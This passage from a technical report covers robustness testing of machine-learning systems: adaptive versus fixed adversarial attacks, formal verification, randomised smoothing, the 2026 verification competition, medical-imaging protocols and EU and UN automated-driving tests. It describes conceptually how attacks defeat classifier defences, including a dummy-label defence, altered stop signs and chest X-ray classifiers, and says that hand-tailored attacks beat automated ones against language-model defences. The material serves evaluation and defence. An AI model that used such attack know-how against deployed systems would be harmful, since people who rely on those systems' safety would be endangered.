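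The usual metric is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the search finds no harmful change. Anyone can confirm a harmful change by running the altered image through the classifier and seeing the wrong label, but a search that finds none may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a careless search can make the system look more robust than it is.

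### How fixed attacks overstated robustness

Many published defences looked stronger than they were because the attacks used to test them searched poorly for harmful images. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by adding a step that responds erratically to small changes, even though the harmful images still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers exposed weak defences. Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could evade ten proposed methods for detecting altered images. Another group found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on obscured gradients. A third group broke all 13 defences it examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020.

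Some evaluators had also used too few steps, unsuitable step sizes or the wrong objective. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists these mistakes among other pitfalls. Carlini and others published a checklist in 2019. According to the summary in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), evaluators should use varied attacks, adapt them to the defence, and verify that each search has converged.

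AutoAttack, from 2020, put part of this advice into a standard program. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of PGD with different objectives, the third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients do not affect it. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack became the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. This made results comparable and prevented evaluators from choosing weak settings.

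A fixed attack such as AutoAttack cannot adapt to a defence that the attack's designers did not foresee. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that doubles the number of labels. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network has 20 outputs, so "cat" has a partner, "dummy cat". AutoAttack alters a cat image so that the network no longer labels it "cat". The network then usually labels it "dummy cat", which the system translates back to "cat", so the final answer is still right. Measured robust accuracy was 58.61 per cent with AutoAttack, but 29.52 per cent when the researchers rewrote the attack objective to require a wrong final answer.

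The main fault in the original measurement was that AutoAttack's objective did not match the required behaviour of the whole system, and more computing would not have fixed this. In another comparison, on one version of this defence, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 56.80 per cent using about 4,900 steps. The adapted attack lowered this to 35.60 per cent with 100 steps, and to 26.42 per cent with 1,000 steps and a wider choice of target labels. An evaluator can avoid such a mismatch by defining a failure in terms of what the user receives.

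Privacy researchers have made a similar mistake by repeatedly using fixed attacks and fixed settings to test new defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that simple adaptations to the attacks revealed substantially more leakage.

The result of an adaptive evaluation depends on the skill and effort of the people who carry it out. A developer that attacks its own product has little reason to try hard, and two teams may get different figures for the same system. The problem is greater for language models, whose attack tests need their own protocols. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that testing these models' defences resembles computer security, where experts tailor attacks by hand, and reports that people are often more successful than automated attacks.

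A fixed attack is still useful as a minimum test for every system and for comparing similar systems. The evaluator can add attacks adapted to the system and count an image as robust only if it withstands every attack. Two checks help to show when an attack is searching poorly. Adding steps to the attack should eventually stop lowering robust accuracy, and robust accuracy should fall to zero if the permitted change is large enough to turn any image into any other. Passing both checks does not guarantee a good search, but failing either one shows that the reported robust accuracy is too high.

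### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each try of an attack has an independent 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 10 per cent for ten tries, 63 per cent for 100 and 95 per cent for 300. Most attackers might therefore need only an afternoon to defeat a system with a reported attack success rate of 1 per cent.

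Real tries are often not independent. A success rate of 1 per cent could also mean that the attack always works on one input in 100 and never works on the other 99. An attacker who picked one input at random would then have a 1 per cent chance of success, however many times they repeated the attack on it. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Extrapolating from a single try could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk, so the evaluator needs to measure success after one, ten and 100 tries on the same inputs and report each figure with its number of tries.

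A test should allow as many requests as an attacker could make in practice. If a product locks an account after five suspicious requests, a limit of five may be reasonable only if opening another account is difficult.

### The short clause in the draft standard

The clause on measuring adversarial robustness in ISO/IEC's 2025 draft on statistical tests has two sentences. According to the first, evaluators can measure it as the misclassification rate under a "fixed maximum input perturbation". The second lists ways to create the perturbation, including the fast gradient sign method, PGD and "mechanistic interpretability techniques", which study a network's internal workings. The clause does not explain how such techniques would produce an attack.

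This is not enough to make a result meaningful. The clause does not require the evaluator to state the distance measure, the number of steps, the attacker's access or the number of attempts, to check for convergence, or to adapt the attack to the system. In fact it requires nothing, since "can" in a standard marks only a possibility. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, PGD gave a misclassification rate of about 39 per cent, while the strongest adapted attack gave about 74 per cent. A developer could report the 39 per cent figure and still follow the clause exactly.

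Other parts of the draft help a little by requiring a threshold set in advance and a documented domain of use. Detailed attack methods soon become outdated, so it is reasonable to leave them out of a general standard. Europe's draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, may be a better place for them. But requiring a full statement of the budget, a convergence check and at least one adapted attack would not tie the standard to any particular method.

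### What a proof can cover

Only a proof can rule out harmful changes that no attack has found. Under ISO/IEC's 2023 standard on formal methods, the evaluator models the network mathematically, states the requirement as a formula, and applies a method that yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

Most proofs concern a local property, for example that a classifier still recognises one particular photograph of a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Such a proof does not apply to other photographs. A global property covers every valid input, so proving one requires defining which inputs are valid. This is feasible for an aircraft's collision-avoidance network, whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, but nobody can specify which combinations of pixels make a picture of a car.

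The standard describes several families of methods, including solvers, which treat the network as a set of constraints and look for an input that satisfies all of them and breaks the requirement. Most current networks are built from linear operations and simple switches such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Each ReLU creates two cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs, as in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance benchmark, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them, but no known method is fast in every case because the problem is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

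Abstract interpretation avoids the separate cases by calculating a simple region that must contain every possible output. If the whole region is safe, so is the network. The region may also contain outputs that the network can never produce, so an unsafe point in it doesn't prove that the network is unsafe.

To check a reachability property, the verifier repeats this calculation for each action. It bounds all the positions an aircraft could be in after one manoeuvre, uses them as the starting points for the next, and checks whether any is a collision. Overestimates can build up from step to step, and the proof holds only if the model of the aircraft's surroundings is right. If the surroundings involve chance, the result is a probability of collision.

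### Interval bounds in a network with two neurons

The simplest form of abstract interpretation replaces each number with an interval. Take a small network with two inputs, *x*₁ = 6 and *x*₂ = 2, and two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The correct label leads by *m* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 5. For the original input, *h*₁ is 8 and *h*₂ is 4, so *m* is 7 and the network classifies the input correctly.

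If each input can change by up to 1, *x*₁ lies between 5 and 7, and *x*₂ between 1 and 3. The smallest possible *h*₁ is 5 + 1 = 6 and the largest is 7 + 3 = 10. For *h*₂, the smallest value combines the lowest *x*₁ with the highest *x*₂, which gives 5 − 3 = 2, and the largest is 7 − 1 = 6. So *m* lies between 6 + 2 − 5 = 3 and 10 + 6 − 5 = 11. Because *m* is always positive, this simple arithmetic proves that the label stays the same for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

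The table repeats the calculation for larger changes.

| Largest change to each input | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Interval for *m* | True range of *m* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 10 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 11 | 5 to 9 | Proof |
| 2 | 4 to 12 | 0 to 8 | −1 to 15 | 3 to 11 | Inconclusive |
| 4 | 0 to 16 | 0 to 12 | −5 to 23 | −1 to 15 | Inconclusive, but a counterexample exists |

In the second row, the label is safe but the intervals are too wide to show it. *h*₁ is lowest when *x*₂ = 0 and *h*₂ is lowest when *x*₂ = 4, so no input can minimize both. In this range the two neurons add up to 2*x*₁, so the lead is 2*x*₁ − 5, which is at least 3. Methods such as CROWN establish this bound by tracking how each neuron depends on the original inputs.

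Splitting the problem also works. If the verifier treats *x*₂ from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4 separately, the lower bound on *m* is 1 in both halves, which completes the proof. This strategy, known as branch and bound, gives a definite answer given enough time, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

In the third row, no method can find a proof, because the input (2, 2) gives *h*₁ = 4, *h*₂ = 0 and *m* = −1.

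The overestimate gets worse in deeper networks because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with plain intervals in networks that read handwritten digits. The final bounds shifted by up to 5.6 in one network and by up to 792 in a deeper one. They remained valid, but bounds that wide are useless if the correct label's score leads by only a few units.

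### Certificates based on random noise

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks that are too large for these methods. It builds a new classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning label to at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, with *p* above one half, no change shorter than

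*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the new classifier's answer. *R* is the certified radius, measured as Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so *R* is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the winning label from the rest. If 1 per cent of the noisy copies fall across the boundary, the image must lie 2.326 standard deviations of the noise from it. An attacker has to move the image that far before half the copies get a different label.

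For an image of 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about five brightness levels to every number. Many attack tests permit a change of eight levels to every number, which amounts to a distance of 1.74 and falls outside that radius.

The certificate is statistical because nobody can run the network on every possible pattern of noise. The evaluator must estimate *p* from a sample and use a lower confidence bound. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, by the same arithmetic as for a run of tests without a failure. An unlucky sample can still produce a radius that is too large, whereas a correct interval calculation has no sampling error. The radius grows slowly with sample size. With 10,000 copies in agreement, the bound on *p* rises to 0.9997 and the radius to about 1.72.

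The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer has to deploy that version and run it many times per image. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of half the full brightness range, and an ordinary network would rarely reach 99 per cent agreement under it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that smoothing works with large transformers, the type of network behind language models, but requires retraining under noise. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. Ongoing research on language models includes *CertMoE* (2026), which applies smoothing to models that route each input through a few of many specialised parts.

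### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares programs that search for proofs and counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers ran 13 tools on rented Amazon computers of equal cost. Each problem had a time limit, often 100 seconds or a few minutes, and the rules generally capped the total time for a set of problems at six hours. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost 150.

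The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The 94 per cent figure depends heavily on which problems the participants chose. Almost a third of the problems came from one set with very small sentence classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, and the winner solved all of those and 91 per cent of the rest. The mix also changes from year to year. The main track had 16 sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 24 in 2026, so comparing totals across years does not measure progress.

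This table shows the winner's results on some of the image problems.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| German road-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

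The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a few pixels, and the vision transformers are harder despite being about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers use self-attention, which multiplies values that all depend on the input, so simple bounds become loose. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence that they are solved, because the problem set's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so the set was unlikely to reveal a false proof. On other sets, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

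Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it lowers accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition classified 57 per cent of clean images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of 8/255 for 35 per cent. Even on networks of this kind, the winner solved only 38 of 60 problems, which the organisers had chosen partly for their difficulty.

Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any bounds. Dividing the work between two GPUs halved the peak memory for one such network. But the largest network in the competition's main track had 138 million parameters, compared with about two billion in Qwen3-VL-2B, the small model from the fog experiment.

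Text models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs, a problem that more memory cannot solve. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. A verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains, so proofs need a domain with more structure. The competition's sentence classifiers avoid the problem by turning each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks a box around the points for known rewordings of a sentence. The box also contains points that match no sentence, and the proof does not cover new rewordings that may fall outside it.

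One benchmark set, SoundnessBench, tests verifiers with counterexamples hidden where gradient searches are unlikely to find them. The winner found 45, while a simple tool that relied on projected gradient descent (PGD) found none. These cases are difficult by design, so the result does not show how often PGD misses failures in ordinary networks. But it does show that a standard attack can find no counterexamples even when they exist.

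Verifiers also make mistakes. The tool NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Rounding also casts doubt on many proofs, because they assume exact arithmetic. In 2026, the organisers ran each counterexample on a fixed software version and let it overturn another tool's proof only if the network's computed output broke the requirement. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

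Attacks and proofs both leave some cases open, so an evaluator who uses them together has three figures to report. On the CIFAR-100 problems, the winner proved 63.5 per cent safe, found counterexamples for 16.5 per cent and left 20 per cent undecided. The share that is safe therefore lies between 63.5 per cent, the only figure a proof alone would give, and 83.5 per cent, the only figure an attack alone would give.

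## Protocols for image recognition, medical imaging and automated driving

Image classifiers, AI systems that read X-rays and driverless cars can all fail because an image is blurred or badly lit, but they need different tests. A tester can run thousands of altered photographs through a classifier in an hour, but cannot ask thousands of patients to have a second X-ray on another machine. Tests of driverless cars must also account for the way a car's mistake changes what its cameras record next.

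### Corruptions and attacks in image recognition

In June 2023, the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 3129-2023, a standard for testing image-recognition services. IEEE (2023) lists the standard as active and describes two classes of perturbation, common corruptions and adversarial attacks. It also describes a set of indicators for these perturbations and a framework for assessing a service under various settings. According to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE 3129-2023*, the standard is for organisations that provide, develop or use such services, and for outside laboratories that score them.

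Because the standard covers services, the system under test includes any resizing or compression the provider applies to a customer's picture. An outside laboratory can add fog or blur to the pictures without the provider's help. Without the network's weights, however, it can't simulate as strong an attacker as the provider can.

Corruptions and adversarial attacks also need separate scores. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often they occur, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. If a service is right on 90 per cent of corrupted pictures and 10 per cent of attacked ones, the average of 50 per cent does not describe its performance in ordinary use or under attack.

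Researchers usually use Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C to test corruptions. Its main test has 15 corruption types, each at five severities, so testing on 2,000 photographs takes 150,000 queries, plus 2,000 for the clean versions.

The usual score compares a network with AlexNet, an early image classifier. For one type of corruption, let *E*ₛ be the network's error rate at severity *s*, *E*₀ its error rate on clean pictures, and *B*ₛ and *B*₀ the same rates for AlexNet:

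Corruption error = Σ*E*ₛ / Σ*B*ₛ

Relative corruption error = Σ(*E*ₛ − *E*₀) / Σ(*B*ₛ − *B*₀)

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for differences in difficulty, since fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Suppose a new network misreads 10 per cent of clean pictures and 20, 25, 30, 40 and 55 per cent at the five levels of fog, while AlexNet misreads 40 per cent of clean pictures and 50, 60, 70, 75 and 85 per cent in fog. The corruption error is 170/340 = 0.5, but the relative error is 120/140, or about 0.86. The new network makes half as many mistakes in fog, mostly because it misreads fewer pictures even without fog. An early version of the benchmark, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), found that robustness by the relative measure had declined from AlexNet to ResNet, a later and more accurate design.

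Neither score can support a robustness claim by itself. Adding up the five levels hides the 55 per cent error rate in the densest fog, and averaging over the 15 types gives each type the same weight, however often it occurs where the product is used. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) also criticises the levels as arbitrary. Testers set them through the parameters of the program that generates the corruption, which may have little to do with how much the image changes. A tester can instead choose levels on a physical scale, such as visibility in metres, and give each level its own pass mark so that the total doesn't hide a poor result at one level.

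It is harder to know when the test set is large and varied enough. One proposed measure is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates beyond a set value. It resembles checking that every line of a program has run in ordinary software testing. But the studies that Wang and colleagues review cast doubt on it. One found that higher coverage did not improve the assessment of robustness, and another that it was associated with fewer detected defects and fewer natural-looking images. Reporting 95 per cent coverage therefore shows little about whether a test set is adequate unless separate evidence links coverage to failures.

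### A kidney-cancer test and a tuberculosis test

In medical imaging, the main choice is whether to test against tampering, a change of hospital, or both. The two studies that Tamponi and colleagues compare differ in this choice.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
| Network | ResNet | Inception V3 |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen |
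| Normal test | Slides from the University of Aachen | Other X-rays from Shenzhen |
| Perturbation | Six attacks: FGSM, PGD, FAB, Square, AutoAttack and AdvDrop | X-rays from the American dataset ChestX-ray8 |
| Severity | Three strengths per attack | No scale |
| Metrics | AUROC before and after, attack success rate | AUROC before and after |

The kidney study tested resistance to tampering, so it needed a range of attacks, a scale of their strength, and a count of how often they succeeded on 450 small sections of the slides. It also tested two defences, training on attacked images and a form of batch normalisation that treats clean and attacked images separately. Two populations differ in many ways at once, so the tuberculosis study had no severity to vary and ran the network on the other population.

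Some of the six listed attacks overlap, because AutoAttack already includes FAB and Square. AdvDrop, which removes detail from an image, adds more variety than running those two again.

Both protocols have gaps. The kidney network had already moved to a new source of slides before it was attacked, so comparing its performance before and after the attack isolates the effect of the attack but does not measure the effect of the move. The tuberculosis test measures the effect of a move but leaves out attacks, although X-rays can be attacked too. *AML* (Tekeste et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes successful attacks on chest X-ray classifiers by people with access to the weights. It also cites a study in which such attacks cut the accuracy of medical networks from more than 87 per cent to almost zero. Leaving attacks out of the tuberculosis test was thus a judgement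 about who might want to alter an X-ray, and a hospital worried about insurance fraud might judge differently.

The cause of any drop in the tuberculosis test score is also hard to identify. The Shenzhen images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones showed features associated with it and included other lung abnormalities. Telling tuberculosis from pneumonia is harder than telling it from a healthy lung. The score could therefore fall even if the American patients and X-ray machines were identical to those in Shenzhen.

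AUROC, the metric both studies used, can stay the same even when a system starts missing more ill patients. It is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it depends only on how the scores rank. Suppose the scores of healthy patients follow a bell curve around 0 and those of ill patients one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the system raises an alarm above 1. It catches 84 per cent of ill patients, and the AUROC is 0.92. Now suppose a scanner at another hospital lowers every score by 1. The ranking does not change, so the AUROC is still 0.92, but the system catches only half of the ill patients. A protocol for a product that raises alarms should therefore fix the alarm level before the product is used at another hospital and measure the share of ill patients caught at each hospital.

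A stronger design would use the same labelling rules at every hospital and record the likely causes of a difference. For computed tomography, Tamponi and colleagues list the scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose. In pathology, a laboratory can scan one glass slide on two machines to get a true matched pair. Doing this with X-rays would mean exposing the patient to radiation twice, so testers mostly have to compare different people.

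The number of hospitals matters more than the number of images. If a test uses 1,000 X-rays from each of five hospitals, and errors at the same hospital have a correlation of only 0.02, the effective sample size is about 240, from the formula for clustered items: 5,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.02). A test at a single new hospital provides only one observation of how performance changes when the system moves, however many images it includes.

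### The operational design domain of a vehicle

Engineers call a driving system's domain of use its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines it as the operating conditions for which the system is specifically designed. These include limits on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. A shuttle's ODD might be one bus route during the day, at speeds up to 50 km/h and without snow.

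A speech recogniser may perform poorly on a dialect outside its domain, provided users know about it, but a vehicle that meets snow at 50 km/h has to respond even if snow is outside its ODD. The regulation therefore provides for a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop, and requires approval authorities to check scenarios at the edge of the ODD. A narrow ODD makes driving tests easier to pass, but the vehicle then reaches the edge more often and has to detect it each time.

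The manufacturer lists the conditions inside the ODD, starting from scenery, weather, traffic and operating limits, and then matches each event with acceptable responses. If another vehicle cuts in, for example, the regulation's table gives the responses "yield, decelerate, stop, follow vehicle". Most of these situations are ordinary, but the manufacturer also has to derive critical scenarios, such as heavy rain or low sun that dazzles a camera, and scenarios in which a part of the vehicle fails. Testers can imitate such a failure by feeding a false signal into one component.

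Engineers describe each scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a vehicle cuts in during rain". A logical scenario gives a range for every relevant quantity. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, so that a simulator or test driver can carry it out. The regulation requires the manufacturer to support the ranges with evidence, such as recorded traffic or accident data, and advises against limiting critical scenarios to values already observed.

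Two international standards cover these subjects more generally. ISO 34502 (2022) provides a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

### A vehicle cutting in during rain

The ranges and values in this table are illustrations.

| Quantity | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 60 to 90 km/h | 80 km/h |
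| Closing speed | 10 to 60 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Time to collision at the cut-in | 0.5 to 3 s | 1.2 s |
| Sideways speed of the other vehicle | 0.5 to 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Rain | 0 to 20 mm per hour | 10 mm per hour |
| Hardest braking the road allows | 5 to 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Light | Day, dusk, night | Dusk |

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so 1.2 seconds at 40 km/h means a gap of 13.3 metres. Five values for each of the six numerical quantities, combined with three kinds of light, give 46,875 concrete scenarios. Some make no sense, such as heavy rain on a road with perfect grip.

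For the pass condition, the European Commission uses a rule based on braking. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into its lane, is above a limit that matches this formula:

*v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here *v* is the closing speed, β the car's maximum deceleration, ρ the time it needs to start braking and τ the time it takes to reach full braking force. The first term is the distance needed to lose the closing speed, *v*²/(2β), divided by *v*. The other two account for the time before braking starts and the time when the car is braking only partly. For a car whose occupants wear seat belts, the values assumed in the regulation are β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 seconds and τ = 0.3 seconds. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the limit is 11.1/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.18 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, which cannot brake as hard, the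 limit at the same speed is 2.47 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

The regulation also requires the car to meet these limits "independently of environmental conditions", but a wet road may not allow braking at 6 m/s². The last column repeats the calculation for 5 m/s².

| Closing speed | Legal limit | Time needed at 5 m/s² |
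|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.53 s |
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 0.81 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 1.36 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 1.92 s |

The concrete scenario, at 1.2 seconds, falls between the two figures for 40 km/h. The law requires the car to avoid the collision, but if it starts braking only at the cut-in, it needs about 15.1 metres and has only 13.3, so it hits the other vehicle at a closing speed of about 15 km/h. If rain also delays detection by 0.1 seconds, the time needed rises by the same amount.

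The car could still pass by starting to brake about 0.2 seconds sooner, when the other vehicle begins to drift across, or by driving 10 km/h slower because of the rain. The lower speed would reduce the closing speed to 30 km/h, and the car would then need only about nine metres of the same 13.3-metre gap. Testers should therefore let the car choose its own speed before the cut-in, because forcing it to drive at 80 km/h would prevent it from slowing down for the rain, which the test should reward. The manufacturer could also exclude such rain from the ODD, but would then have to show that the car detects the rain and stops safely.

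Other situations have different pass conditions. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The regulation therefore sets a standard even for unavoidable collisions. A manufacturer may depart from the regulation's limits if it documents its own assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk, and supports them with data from vehicles in use.

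### Dividing the tests between simulator, track and road

A simulator can run all 46,875 scenarios, but a team on a track, with a soft dummy vehicle and artificial rain, might run only the few dozen closest to the limit. On public roads, the team has to wait for another driver to cut in.

The EU regulation requires the approval authority to test selected functions on a track and check the car's overall behaviour on real roads. Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage, but it cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes.

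The United Nations is introducing rules with the same three parts. *ADS* (2026), from the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, describes a requirement for virtual, track and real-world testing and a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and simulators must meet strict credibility criteria.

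The UN's vehicle forum approved the rules on 24 June 2026, but the regulation on approving vehicles, No. 185, is still a draft in early December. A formal notice of 30 July opened a six-month period for objections (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was too early for No. 185. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomed the vote but called the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

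*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds detailed tests for cars that park themselves. It caps their speed at 30 km/h and, unlike the general rule, requires them to avoid every collision with anything in their path. Testers place an object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or within a metre of the top of a ramp. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. Under this rule alone, testers could use a larger dummy for a system that cannot detect a toddler. As a safeguard, the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand further scenarios.

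In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating the AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's procedures for data, development, testing and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that this would avoid AI tests for each product and a new approval for each model update, which is attractive when models change every few weeks. But inspecting procedures does not establish whether the current version brakes in time in the rain, so somebody still has to run that test and report the result.

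### Miles driven and scenarios covered

Companies often support safety claims with the distance their cars have driven. The 2022 regulation suggests an indicative target for new systems of no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours. A fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that it meets this target. The arithmetic is the same as for a run of tests without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years. Strictly, the result would apply only to the software they used and the roads where they drove.

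Scenario tests need far less driving. Suppose the manufacturer allots cut-ins in rain a tenth of the target death rate, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, and a car meets one such cut-in every ten hours. Each cut-in may then cause at most 10⁻⁷ deaths on average. If one in 1,000 of these collisions is fatal, the car may collide in at most one cut-in in 10,000. A simulator can run about 30,000 cut-ins overnight, and if none ends in a collision, the car meets this limit with about 95% confidence, as long as the tester draws the cut-ins at random with realistic frequencies.

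The saving depends on knowing how often cut-ins occur and how many are fatal, and on having an accurate simulator, none of which test driving on real roads requires. Any scenario missing from the list is also counted as having no risk. As with neuron coverage, the value of covering a high share of the listed scenarios depends on the quality of the list.

Road driving is better for checking whether the list of scenarios is complete than for measuring the death rate. Suppose test cars drive 100,000 hours and meet no dangerous situation missing from the list. With 95 per cent confidence, such situations occur, on average, less than three times per 100,000 hours. That upper limit is still 300 times the target death rate, so it is reassuring only if fewer than one in 300 of these situations would kill somebody. Miles driven are therefore weak evidence of safety by themselves, but a team that reports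 only scenario results cannot know which situations it left out. The EU regulation calls for both an overall target and a separate criterion for each safety-relevant scenario.

### The gap between simulation and the road

Evidence on this gap is limited, given how much testing relies on simulators. Some of it comes from attacks on road signs. Tekeste and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that a classifier misclassified them as speed-limit signs. The attack always worked in controlled conditions and worked 84.8 per cent of the time when the signs were seen from a passing car. Another study, of complete vehicles sold in the United States in 2023, found a misrecognition rate of about 33 per cent.

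These figures suggest that a laboratory test of one component can exaggerate the danger to a whole car, which captures many images of a sign as it approaches and may have other sensors. But the studies used different systems and attacks, so the fall from 100 to 33 per cent does not measure the size of that exaggeration. Tests with synthetic weather can also be misleading, as Agnihotri and colleagues found with fog.

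A manufacturer can measure the gap between its simulator and reality by running the same concrete scenarios in simulation and on a track. The EU regulation requires it to show the "correlation of the outcome with physical tests". The manufacturer also needs to know the size of the error, because a simulator that always leaves the car 60 centimetres more room than it has on the track would still correlate perfectly with the track results. If the simulator overstates the room by 60 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, a car should pass only if it stops with at least 1.2 metres to spare in simulation.

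Such a correction is most reliable for scenarios similar to those tested on the track. But teams use simulators mainly for situations too dangerous to stage, where they cannot check the correction. They can reduce this problem by testing the parts separately, for example by measuring the tyres' grip on a wet track and the sensors' range in real rain, and then using both measurements in the simulator.

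In the table below, only the driving limit comes from a regulation. The other thresholds are examples that a developer would have to justify based on the harm an error could cause.

| System | Perturbation | Test environment | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition service | Fog at visibilities of 60, 30 and 15 metres | One fixed version, queried as a customer would | Performance drop on matched pairs | Upper end of the 95 per cent interval below 7 points at each visibility |
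| Image-recognition service | Attack that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 | The same version, with the attacker's access and number of queries stated | Robust accuracy | At least 80 per cent under the strongest attack tried |
| Medical classifier | Move to a new hospital or scanner | Archived images from several hospitals, with the same labelling rules and a fixed alarm level | Share of ill patients caught | Lower end of the 95 per cent interval above 90 per cent at every hospital |
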